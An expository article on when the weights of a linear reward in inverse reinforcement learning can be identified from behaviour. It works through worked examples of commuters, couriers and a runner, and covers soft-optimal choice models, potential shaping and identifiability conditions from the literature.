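# Identifiability of Linear Reward Weights in Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hand-Selected Features

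## Learning what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from a record of what they do. It represents what they want as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how good it is for the person. Researchers often choose a few measurable features the person might care about, such as travel time, tolls or muscle effort, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. They then estimate the weights from the person's behaviour. The weights are identifiable if unlimited data on that behaviour would be enough to determine them.

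Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The programmer supplies the reward, and the program learns how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning is so named because it works in the opposite direction, inferring a reward from behaviour.

### The decision problem

Both problems use the same model of a decision-maker, the Markov decision process. For a woman driving to work each morning, the *state* is where her car is, plus anything else that affects her next choice, such as the hour and the traffic ahead. The *actions* are what she can do from there, such as turn off, carry on or change lane. The *transitions* give the probability of each next state, given the present state and her action, because the ring road may be clear or jammed. ("Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything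 before the present state.) The *reward* r(s,a) is the number attached to taking action a in state s. The *discount factor* γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ.

A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The driver's policy therefore covers even junctions she has never reached. The *value* of a policy is the expected total discounted reward from following it. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, here one morning's drive. Researchers nearly always work from demonstrations. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that traffic datasets contain plenty of real trajectories, but nobody has a table of what a driver would do in every situation.

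Suppose the ring road takes 20 minutes on four mornings out of five and 45 on the fifth, for an average of 25, and has a €2 toll. The back streets take 30 minutes and cost nothing.

### The inverse problem

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form. A later paper, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), restates the most basic version as whether, given a known environment (the decision process without its reward) and a policy that is optimal in it, we can deduce the reward function that makes the policy optimal. Ng and Russell treated three cases of increasing difficulty. In the first, the researcher knows the entire policy, and there are few enough states to list a reward for each in a table. In the second, the policy is still known, but there may be infinitely many states, so a linear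 formula replaces the table. In the third, realistic case, the researcher has only a finite set of observed trajectories. In all three cases, they found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

They had two motives, which Rawat and Rust (2026) quote from the original in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The first was scientific. Reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how humans and animals learn, and testing such a model requires knowing what reward the learner is pursuing. The second was practical. An engineer who wants a machine to behave well has to give it an objective, and a good one is surprisingly hard to write down.

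Arora and Doshi use a car merging onto a congested freeway to show how hard it is to specify a reward by hand. A designer might give +1 for actions that narrow the speed difference between the car and the traffic, and −1 for actions that widen it. This reward ignores the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer adds terms, watches what happens and adjusts. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) reported that people commonly tweak rewards by hand until the behaviour looks right. They based this on their own work on robots and on conversations with engineers in industry. They wrote that they could both drive competently but were not confident they could specify a reward for driving well. Demonstrating good driving is easier, and it is also how people teach teenagers to drive.

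The usual reason for inferring a reward, rather than directly learning a policy (which action the driver takes in each state), is that a reward should survive changes that make a policy useless. If a bridge closes, a memorised list of turnings no longer works, but the driver's dislike of delay is unchanged. Arora and Doshi make the same argument for smaller changes, such as more noise in the transitions. The argument is sound for the driver's true reward, but it applies to an estimated reward only if the estimate is right in the respects that the change makes relevant.

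### A reward built from features

A *feature* is a measurable quantity of a state, action or trajectory that the researcher lets the reward depend on. Stack the features into a vector φ(s,a), give each a weight, and the reward is

r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + w_kφ_k(s,a).

For the commuter, let φ₁ be the minutes a stretch of road takes and φ₂ the euros she pays on it. Both weights should be negative, so suppose they are −1 per minute and −2 per euro.

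Linearity makes the value of a policy very simple. Since the weights are constants, they come outside the expectation:

V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) is the policy's *feature expectation*, the expected discounted total of each feature when someone follows π. Whatever the weights are, a policy's value depends on the policy only through this vector. Discounting makes little difference over half an hour, so we can ignore it. The ring road then has feature expectation (25, 2) and the back streets (30, 0). With weights (−1, −2), their values are −25 − 4 = −29 and −30, so the ring road is better by one.

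The most obvious reason researchers pick features by hand is to reduce the number of unknowns. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid, which has 16,384 states. They divided it into 64 square regions with one feature each, so they had to estimate 64 weights instead of 16,384 separate rewards.

Fewer unknowns need less data. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm performs within ε of the demonstrator, with probability at least 1 − δ, if it has at least

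m = (2k / (ε(1−γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features. Doubling the features slightly more than doubles the requirement. The number of states does not appear in the formula at all, which is remarkable when a driving problem can have millions. But the guarantee is about performance, and the algorithm can meet it with the wrong weights.

A short list of weights is also easy to read. Under the commuter's weights, a euro is as bad as two minutes, which puts her time at €30 an hour, a figure she could confirm or dispute. In one early success that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, few enough for a person to go through, and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. According to Rawat and Rust, the route-preference model that Barnes and colleagues built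 from Google Maps data in 2024 improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent, but its 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, are too many for anyone to read one by one. Some researchers who start with a neural network later want a short list of parameters as well. Rawat and Rust cite work by Liang and colleagues (2025), who trained a deep model of travel choices and then fitted a simple choice model to its output to get preference parameters they could interpret.

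Hand-picked objectives have also worked well in the past. Abbeel and Ng cite Hogan's 1984 proposal that primates move their limbs to minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. That one quantity, chosen by a scientist, accounted for much complicated motion. Linear rewards are still the normal assumption. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) adopts them and calls them standard.

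A list of features is a hypothesis about what the person cares about. Abbeel and Ng remark that the "true" reward in driving is perhaps "personal happiness", which is very hard to compute from the position of a car. Following distance, speed and lane are stand-ins for happiness.

### Two models of the person

To infer reward from behaviour, the researcher also needs an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. The two standard assumptions both use the long-run value of an action, Q(s,a), which is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of continuing from the next state.

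A *perfectly optimal* demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q. With the weights above, the commuter takes the ring road every morning. The basic version of the problem assumes this kind of demonstrator, but real data easily violates the assumption. Two people in the same recorded state often do different things, and so does one person on different days. Barring exact ties, the model gives every action but the best a probability of zero, so a single morning on the back streets rules out weights that otherwise fit her behavior well.

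A *soft-optimal* demonstrator takes better actions more often, according to the softmax formula:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ).

The parameter σ is the *temperature*, which sets how random the choices are. (Some papers use its reciprocal, the inverse temperature.) The commuter's two routes differ in value by 1. At σ = 1 she takes the ring road on 73 percent of mornings, and at σ = 5 on 55 percent. At σ = 0.1 she takes the back streets about once in 22,000 mornings. As σ falls towards zero, the model approaches the perfectly optimal one, and as σ grows without limit, the two routes become equally likely.

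When there are several choices in a row, a soft-optimal person's future choices will be random too, and Q has to allow for that. The value of being in a state is then

V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ),

a smoothed version of the maximum, and Q(s,a) is r(s,a) plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Not every method that uses the softmax formula takes this step. Rawat and Rust note that an early Bayesian method, published by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, put the perfectly optimal Q into the formula, which treats the randomness as plain error by someone whose plans do not allow for it.

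Economists developed this model first, from the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, to estimate preferences from records of repeated decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives typical examples, such as workers choosing among job offers, shoppers redeeming coupons, and physicians deciding on treatments. In the economists' version, the person chooses optimally, but each action carries a private bonus or penalty on top of r(s,a) that the researcher can't see, such as a wish to pass a certain bakery that morning. If these shocks are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, her choice probabilities follow the softmax formula exactly. The machine-learning version has no hidden shocks. Instead, the person earns a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping her choices spread out, and this gives the same formula.

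Kang proves that when the two models' scales match and the shocks average zero, the models imply the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of observed behaviour, so no one can tell them apart from a record of states and actions. They make quite different assumptions about the person, though. Rawat and Rust, writing partly as economists, doubt the entropy model because they question why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. Either model can be used to estimate reward weights, but real people often don't fit the formula that both models share.

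### Three things to do with the answer

People fit reward weights for different purposes, and some purposes ask much more of the weights than others.

The least demanding is to copy the behaviour in the setting where it was recorded. Here the weights need not be right. If a learner's feature expectation lies within ε of the demonstrator's, then for any weight vector of length at most 1,

|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ ε.

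So the learner does almost as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, even though no one knows what that standard is. Abbeel and Ng built their algorithm on this inequality and said that it does not necessarily recover the true reward. Predicting behavior under unchanged conditions doesn't require the true reward either. According to Rawat and Rust, when Ziebart and colleagues modelled the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers in 2008, they correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of held-out paths. It would be hasty, though, to take this as evidence about what the drivers would do under a new road toll.

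The weights begin to matter for the second purpose, predicting behaviour in a new setting, which is the economists' main aim. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has rarely changed the rate by much, so past data show little about how people respond to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what those owners would do under others. In their calculations, a lower tax on new cars, paired with a higher one on petrol, left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results depend on the estimated preferences still holding when the tax changes.

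Suppose a commuter always chooses optimally and takes the ring road every day, paying a €2 toll to save five minutes. Her choice shows only that a euro is worth less than two and a half minutes to her. An analyst who guesses that a euro is worth one minute to her will reproduce every drive on record. If the toll then rises to €4, the analyst will predict that she stays on the ring road. But if a euro is actually worth two minutes to her, she will leave it, because €4 is worth eight minutes to her and the ring road saves only five.

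Interpreting the weights as a person's priorities is the most demanding use of them. A health economist studying how physicians trade risk against benefit needs the weights themselves, as does a planner estimating what commuters' time is worth. Correct predictions are not enough for this. Any rate between 1.25 and 2.5 minutes per euro correctly predicts the commuter's choice both before and after the toll goes up, but the implied value of her time ranges from €24 to €48 an hour.

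## What it means for reward weights to be identified

An analyst who observes the ring-road commuter's choice on one morning can infer that a euro is worth less than two and a half minutes to her. She makes the same choice every morning, so ten more years of data would not narrow that range. Identification concerns limits of this kind, which remain no matter how much data is collected.

To define it, fix the environment, the features and the assumption about how reward produces behaviour. Each weight vector w then implies a probability distribution P_w over trajectories. The weights are *identified* if different vectors always imply different distributions, so that P_w = P_w′ only when w = w′. Otherwise, unlimited data can only narrow the weights to the *identified set*, which contains every vector that would produce exactly the observed behaviour. (A perfectly optimal demonstrator may break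 ties in any way, so for such a person the identified set contains every w under which the observed policy is optimal.)

Identification is separate from estimation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, divide the task into two steps. The analyst first estimates the policy by counting how often the person takes each action in each state, and these frequencies approach the true probabilities as the record grows. The analyst then treats the policy as known and asks which rewards would produce it. More data helps only with the first step. Kang likewise describes non-identification as a fact about the model, which no choice of estimator can change. In response, some researchers estimate the whole set of rewards that fit and postpone choosing one, an approach Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli describe in *Offline Inverse RL*.

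### What perfectly optimal choices reveal

If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, no policy has a higher value than hers. The value of a policy is w·μ(π). Write μ_E for her feature expectation and μ_π for that of any policy π. Then w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_π, or

w·(μ_E − μ_π) ≥ 0 for every policy π.

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) present this inequality as the starting point of inverse reinforcement learning. There are infinitely many policies, but checking the deterministic ones is enough because the feature expectation of a randomised policy is a weighted average of theirs.

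Each inequality confines w to one side of a plane through the origin. The vectors that satisfy all of them form a cone, so any positive multiple of a solution, or sum of two solutions, is also a solution. The inequalities therefore never determine the scale of the weights. The cone also always contains w = 0, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) gives this all-zero reward as the trivial example of why the problem is ill-posed.

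Requiring strict inequalities rules out the zero vector but little else. If the demonstrator's policy is strictly better than every alternative, it stays better when the weights change slightly in any direction, so the cone of consistent weights has some width. With two or more features, the demonstrations then don't determine even the ratio of the weights. Only a demonstrator who is exactly indifferent between two policies, and shows it by using both, could reveal that ratio.

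Suppose a courier can reach a depot by three routes. The bridge route takes 20 minutes and covers 10 km, the coast route takes 30 minutes and covers 15 km, and the valley route takes 24 minutes and covers 12 km. All the roads are equally slow, at 30 km an hour, so the minutes are always twice the kilometres. If w₁ is the weight per minute and w₂ the weight per kilometre, a route of d km has the reward

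2d·w₁ + d·w₂ = d(2w₁ + w₂).

If the courier always takes the bridge, then 10(2w₁ + w₂) must be at least as large as 12(2w₁ + w₂) and 15(2w₁ + w₂). This holds exactly when 2w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. Half of all possible weight vectors satisfy this condition, including (−1, 1.5), which describes a courier who enjoys each kilometre but dislikes the two minutes it takes even more.

### What choice shares reveal

A soft-optimal courier uses all three routes, and the shares carry more information. In the ratio of two softmax probabilities the denominators cancel, so for any two routes A and B

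σ·log(p_A/p_B) = w·(φ_A − φ_B).

Each pair of routes gives one linear equation in the weights. Suppose the temperature σ is 1, and the courier takes the bridge on about 49 percent of trips, the coast on 18 percent and the valley on 33 percent. Before rounding, the log ratio of bridge to coast is 1 and that of bridge to valley is 0.4, so

−10w₁ − 5w₂ = 1
−4w₁ − 2w₂ = 0.4.

The bottom equation is the top one multiplied by 0.4. Both reduce to 2w₁ + w₂ = −0.2, so the identified set is a line.

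Counting equations is not enough to detect this problem. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a game in which one player, the follower, has a linear reward with d weights. An analyst cannot recover the weights from a fixed pair of policies if the follower has fewer than d + 1 actions. The courier meets this requirement, with three actions for two weights. But the paper's full condition is that the linear system has rank d, meaning it has as many independent equations as weights, and the courier's system has rank one. The redundant equation can still be used to check the model. If the courier's coast and valley shares were swapped, no weights on time and distance would fit them.

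*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a general version for soft-optimal choices over many steps, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the best attainable value with respect to the weights. For a single choice, this is the covariance matrix of the features across the person's choices, divided by σ. Two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when the Hessian maps their difference to zero, and the directions it maps to zero do not depend on the weights. The identified set is therefore always a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. For the courier, the variance of time is 13.6, the variance of distance is 3.4 and the covariance is 6.8. The unidentified direction is (1, −2), which means that raising the weight per minute by 1 and lowering the weight per kilometre by 2 leaves every route's reward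 unchanged.

More trips make the estimate of 2w₁ + w₂ more precise, but they don't show where on the line the courier's weights are. The standard error of 2w₁ + w₂ is about 0.054 after 100 trips and about 0.0054 after 10,000. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error of the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and that no estimator can beat this rate when the environment is deterministic and the model is correct. But they measure the error with the Hessian, so errors in unidentified directions don't count. By that measure, the distance between the weights (−0.1, 0) and (0, −0.2), which both lie on the courier's line, is zero.

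### Equal fit, opposite forecasts

A courier with weights (−0.1, 0) cares only about time, while one with weights (0, −0.2) cares only about distance, perhaps because that courier pays for the fuel. Both would use the three routes in the same proportions.

Now suppose a motorway opens that covers 15 km in 10 minutes, and the courier has to choose between it and the bridge. For the courier who cares about time, the motorway is worth −1 and the bridge −2, so the softmax formula puts 73 percent of trips on the motorway. For the courier who cares about distance, the values are −3 and −2, and the motorway gets 27 percent. An analyst who happened to fit one vector could make a confident forecast, and nothing in the old data would show that the opposite forecast had equal support. If neither weight can be positive, 27 and 73 percent are the limits. Without that condition, some point on the line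 predicts any share strictly between 0 and 100 percent. (A record of choices between the motorway and the bridge would settle both weights, since the motorway breaks the proportion between minutes and kilometres.)

Cao and colleagues connect this concern with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change systematically when government policy does. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) add that rewards that fit equally well can give different accounts of what the person wants. A company deciding whether to pay its couriers for time or for fuel would face this problem even before any motorway opened.

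### Scale and temperature

The courier's line depended on knowing that the temperature σ was 1. Choice shares depend on the weights only through w/σ, so doubling both the weights and the temperature leaves the shares unchanged. This also holds for choices over many steps, where every long-run value doubles too. If σ is unknown, the shares show only that 2w₁ + w₂ = −0.2σ for some positive σ, which means only that 2w₁ + w₂ is negative. The courier who always took the bridge already showed that this sum was at most zero, so the exact percentages for three routes tell us only one more thing about the weights alone, which is that the sum isn't zero.

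The usual solution is to set the temperature to 1 by convention. Kang does this in the economists' model by giving the hidden shocks a scale of one, and in the entropy model by giving the entropy bonus a coefficient of one. This is harmless for predicting a single person as long as the true temperature stays the same, because the motorway forecast also depends only on w/σ.

Kang distinguishes a normalisation, which fixes a free number without limiting the preferences the model can represent, from a restriction, which does limit them. Setting σ = 1 here is a normalisation. Setting w₂ = 0 is a restriction because it rules out couriers who care about distance, even though it also picks out one point on the line and fits the old shares perfectly. It also fixes the motorway forecast at 73 percent by assumption.

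The convention makes it hard to compare weights between people. Suppose another courier uses the bridge, the valley and the coast on 41, 34 and 25 percent of trips. With σ = 1, the fitted value of 2w₁ + w₂ is −0.1, half as large as before. This courier may mind long drives half as much, or just as much but choose twice as randomly, with σ = 2. Both explanations fit the shares equally well. Ratios of weights avoid this problem because σ cancels, so if the data identify the weights up to scale, an analyst can work out how many minutes a euro is worth without knowing σ.

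### When the reward is unique but the weights are not

Like the scale of the reward, an added constant often cannot be identified. Cao and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every reward leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged. In their setting the process never ends, so every policy collects the constant equally often. (If the driver's choices affect how long a trip lasts, a constant per step does matter, because it rewards or penalizes longer trips.) The courier makes one choice per trip, so adding 5 to the reward for all three routes would not change the shares. Without the linear model, the shares therefore determine only the differences between rewards, with the bridge 0.4 above the valley and 1 above the coast.

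With the linear model and σ = 1, the rewards are exactly −2 for the bridge, −2.4 for the valley and −3 for the coast. Every point on the line gives these rewards, so the reward function on the existing routes is unique even though the weights are not. The free constant disappears because no weights on time and distance can give all three routes the same non-zero reward.

Shehab and colleagues state that, in general, the added constant remains free if the span of the features contains the constant functions, and that behaviour may determine the reward exactly if it does not. In the courier example, the extra precision comes from the assumption that a trip of no minutes and no kilometres is worth zero, not from the courier's choices. Adding a feature equal to 1 on every trip would make the constant free again.

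Non-unique weights are sometimes harmless. If an analyst enters distance in both kilometres and miles, the two weights can't be separated, but they don't need to be, because kilometres and miles stay in proportion on every road. Non-uniqueness does matter for the courier, whose minutes and kilometres were in proportion only on three slow roads.

Identification has further grades when a person makes several choices in a row. Shehab and colleagues call two rewards policy equivalent if they produce the same behaviour in every state the person could reach. Two rewards are trajectory equivalent if their totals over each possible trajectory differ by a constant, which in the weaker version can depend on the starting state. They are state-action equivalent if they differ by the same constant for every action in every state. State-action equivalence implies trajectory equivalence, which implies policy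 equivalence, but the reverse implications can fail. Shehab and colleagues call a model strongly identifiable if behaviour determines the reward up to state-action equivalence.

They tested for this on a five-by-five grid, with trajectories of 15 steps. A move went as intended 90 percent of the time, and otherwise the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell or stayed put. The model was strongly identifiable from any starting cell, but it no longer was when they removed the option of staying put. If the cells are coloured like a chequerboard and every move changes the colour, then a bonus on black cells and an equal penalty on white ones add the same total to every trajectory from a given start, so they can't be inferred from behaviour. This is a case of potential shaping, which adds to the reward the change in some function of state from one step to the next.

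### Imitation without identification

A learner can do nearly as well as the demonstrator even when the weights are not identified, because Abbeel and Ng's inequality guarantees nearly equal value to any policy that nearly matches the demonstrator's feature expectations. The inequality needs a bound on the weights because their scale is otherwise arbitrary, and large weights can turn a small gap in feature expectations into a large gap in value. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1. The slides from McGill University allow each weight to be as large as 1 but use a stricter measure of the gap, the sum of the absolute differences across all features.

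The algorithm closes the gap without knowing the true weights. Its simpler version starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

1. Set w equal to μ_E minus the feature expectation of the current mix of policies.
2. Compute the policy that is optimal for the reward w·φ.
3. Add this policy to the mix in the proportion that brings the feature expectation closest to μ_E, and stop if the remaining distance is at most ε.

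This works because the policy from step 2 scores at least as high on w as the demonstrator does, whatever the demonstrator was really after. There is always a policy to add that reaches at least as far in the required direction. The demonstrator does not even have to be optimal. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows no faster than

k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)),

where k is the number of features, and that a mix of at most k + 1 policies is enough.

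The algorithm finishes almost at once on the data from the soft-optimal courier, who averages 23.1 minutes and 11.6 km per trip. If the starting policy always takes the coast route, at 30 minutes and 15 km, then w is (−6.9, −3.4), and the optimal policy for that reward always takes the bridge. Taking the bridge on 69 percent of trips and the coast on 31 percent matches the courier's averages, so the gap is zero and the algorithm stops.

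The vector (−6.9, −3.4) is the gap at the start. It is not an estimate of what the courier cares about, which could still be time alone or distance alone. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the equivalent step in the other version of the algorithm as training a classifier to distinguish the expert from every policy found so far.

The resulting policy also imitates the courier poorly, because it never takes the valley route, which the courier took on a third of trips. Calling it as good as the courier's own policy assumes that the true reward lies in the span of the features. If the courier sometimes drives through the valley to stop at a bakery, the learned policy misses a benefit that minutes and kilometres do not measure.

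Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a modern form of the same premise. If the reward used to judge the learner belongs to the class of rewards the analyst is fitting, their method directly limits the loss in performance, even if the learner's distribution of trajectories differs considerably from the demonstrator's. For a reward outside the class, they rely on a bound that is small only if the learner closely reproduces that whole distribution.

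Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also compares the learner with what the demonstrator did, which may differ from what the demonstrator would do now. After the motorway opens, the learner's mix of bridge and coast is still worth −2.3 per trip, whether the courier's weights are (−0.1, 0) or (0, −0.2). The motorway is worth −1 under the first pair and −3 under the second, so the matched averages don't determine whether switching to it would gain the courier 1.3 per trip or lose 0.7.

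## Weight changes that leave behaviour unchanged

When a person makes several choices in a row, the rewards of single steps can change a great deal without affecting what she does, provided the changes cancel over the whole trip. Suppose a driver leaves home by a bridge or a tunnel, and each has only one road on to work. She is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1 and takes the bridge on 73 percent of mornings, so the total reward of the bridge trip must be 1 higher than that of the tunnel trip. Perhaps she dislikes the tunnel, with a reward of −1, and cares about nothing else. Or perhaps she enjoys the tunnel, with a reward of 3, but then has to cross an industrial estate, with a reward of −4. The tunnel trip totals −1 in both cases, so her choices can't show which account is right.

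The two drivers no longer make the same choices when the roads change. Suppose a new exit lets drivers skip the estate, and the new road adds no reward or penalty. The driver who dislikes the tunnel will still use it on 27 percent of mornings, compared with 95 percent for the driver who likes the tunnel and dislikes the estate.

### Potential shaping

To get from the disliked tunnel to the disliked estate, we added 4 on the way to the tunnel exit and took 4 away on the road beyond it. The general recipe is to choose any function Φ of the state, known as a *potential*, and add

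γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of each step, where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. In the example there is no discounting, and Φ is 4 at the tunnel exit and 0 everywhere else. Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted additions sum to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because everything in between cancels. If the process never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, which leaves only −Φ(s₀), and no action can change where the person started. If the process does end, the potential has to be zero at the end.

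Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied these additions in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a way to give learning programs hints without changing which policy was best. They traced some well-known bugs in hand-made hints to bonuses that do not come from a potential. For example, a robot that earns a point for every metre it moves towards its goal, and loses nothing for moving away, can collect points forever by going in circles. They also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, can make the learned policy suboptimal unless we know more about the environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended this to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

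What was a convenience for engineers designing rewards is an obstacle for anyone trying to infer one.

### Any value function will do

For a soft-optimal person, potential shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward, once we know the temperature. The derivation is short. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Since Q(s,a) is r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], we can rearrange this as

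r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Unlimited data gives the analyst the policy π and the transition probabilities, but not the value function V. The first theorem of Cao and colleagues is that V could be anything. Pick any function v of the state and use it in place of V to define a reward. Then r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] equals σ log π(a|s) + v(s), and the soft value of state s is

σ log Σₐ exp((σ log π(a|s) + v(s))/σ) = v(s) + σ log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s),

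because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function for this reward. With γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, so v really is the value function, and the observed π is the soft-optimal policy.

Two rewards built this way from v₁ and v₂ differ by potential shaping with Φ = v₂ − v₁. Two rewards therefore produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who established it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

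Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. A five-by-five grid with four actions per cell has 100 unknown rewards, one for each action in each cell. The four action probabilities in each cell must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 75 independent numbers. The other 25 are the values of the cells, which the policy doesn't determine.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward σ log π(a|s). For the driver, this is −0.31 for the bridge, −1.31 for the tunnel and 0 for the roads beyond. Few people would describe what they want this way, but *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. Always taking the bridge is worth 1 more than always taking the tunnel under all three of the driver's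 possible rewards, because shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy that starts in the same place.

The qualifier "in the same environment" is needed because a reward of the form r(s,a) contains the bonus averaged over the states that action a led to in the original environment. If the action now leads somewhere else, the bonus stays, but the later deduction that cancelled it may not. When the driver's tunnel got a new exit, for example, the extra 4 for the tunnel remained but the −4 for the estate no longer applied. Ng, Harada and Russell attach the bonus to the move from s to s′ instead, so it cancels whatever the transitions are.

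### Linear rewards

If the reward is w·φ(s,a), changing the weights by a vector ξ changes the reward by ξ·φ(s,a). This leaves behaviour unchanged exactly when ξ·φ(s,a) is potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this, except that the condition need not hold for state-action pairs the person never visits. Their proof extends earlier ones from finite tables of states and actions to continuous ones, such as the position and speed of a car. With a handful of features, most directions of ξ will fail the shaping condition, so the weights can be identified along them.

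The first derivative of the optimal value with respect to the reward weights is the feature expectation, so the Hessian of the optimal value measures how the feature expectation responds when the weights change. The Hessian maps the unidentified directions to zero, so it can be used to find them.

Its formula uses the *advantage* of each feature. This is how much more of the feature the person can expect to accumulate from now on if she takes a given action, compared with her average over the actions she might take in that state. If A(s,a) is the vector of these advantages, then

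H = (1/σ) Σₜ E[A(sₜ,aₜ) A(sₜ,aₜ)ᵀ],

so that ξᵀHξ = (1/σ) Σₜ E[(ξ·A(sₜ,aₜ))²]. In words, the Hessian measures how much each feature's advantage varies across the actions the person takes, and how far the advantages of different features vary together. A direction ξ is unidentified when the combination ξ·φ has zero advantage for every action taken.

Let h = ξ·φ, and let V_h(s) be the total h that the person can expect from state s onwards. Zero advantage means that h(s,a) + E[V_h(s′)] = V_h(s) for every action a. So h(s,a) = V_h(s) − E[V_h(s′)], which is potential shaping with the potential −V_h.

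Suppose a runner has an hour to cover 10 km. She can start fast, running 7 km in the first half hour and 3 km in the second, or start slow and run 3 km and then 7 km. The road climbs towards the end, so the fast start takes 4 units of effort in total and the slow start takes 6. The features are kilometres and effort. Both actions cover 10 km, so kilometres have zero advantage for each. If the weight on effort is −0.5 and the temperature is 1, she starts fast on 73 percent of runs and uses 4.54 units of effort on average. The effort advantages are then −0.54 for the fast start and 1.46 for the slow one. The Hessian entry for effort is 0.79, and the other entries are zero. Changing the weight on kilometres from 3 to −3 would therefore leave her behaviour unchanged.

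Changing the weights would change the 0.79 but not the zeros. A soft-optimal person takes every available action with nonzero probability whatever her weights, so the set of possible trajectories stays the same.

### Trips with a deadline

Cao and colleagues' theorem leaves one free number for every state, yet Shehab and colleagues found that behaviour on an open five-by-five grid determined the reward up to a constant. The results differ because Shehab and colleagues' trajectories stopped after 15 steps. In a process that never ends, the person faces the same problem every time she returns to a state, so her policy never changes. With a deadline, her choices depend on how much time is left. On the last step only the immediate reward matters, on the step before it the next reward matters too, and so on. If the reward does not change over time, the same reward must be consistent with all these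 policies.

Some ambiguity can remain even when the horizon is finite. A bonus that depends only on the state has no effect on behaviour if no action can change the bonus's expected future total. For example, a bonus for being on one colour of a chequerboard has no effect if every move changes the colour.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows when this can happen if actions have deterministic outcomes. Without discounting, the probability of a soft-optimal trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward divided by σ. The differences in total reward between trajectories from the same starting point can therefore be calculated from their relative frequencies. The remaining problem is to work out the reward of each step from the totals.

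Cao and colleagues have a small example with three places. From A one can go to B or C, from C only to B, and from B only back to A. Here are three trips that each visit seven places, with the letters also standing for the reward at each place:

| Trip | Total reward |
|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3A + 2B + 2C |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3A + 3B + C |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4A + 3B |

Subtracting the middle total from the top one gives C − B, and subtracting it from the bottom one gives A − C. So the trips determine all three rewards up to a shared additive constant.

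This works because the map has a loop of two steps (A to B to A) and a loop of three (A to C to B to A). Suppose a person can get from any state and action to any other, outcomes are certain, and trips are long enough. Kim and colleagues prove that the reward is then identified up to a constant exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. If every move on a chequerboard changes the colour, all loops have even length, so the reward is not identified up to a constant. Being able to stay put in a single place is enough to meet the condition, because staying put is a loop of one step. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist inferring what mice want from their movements in a maze of cheese, scents and traps should give the mice somewhere to stand still.

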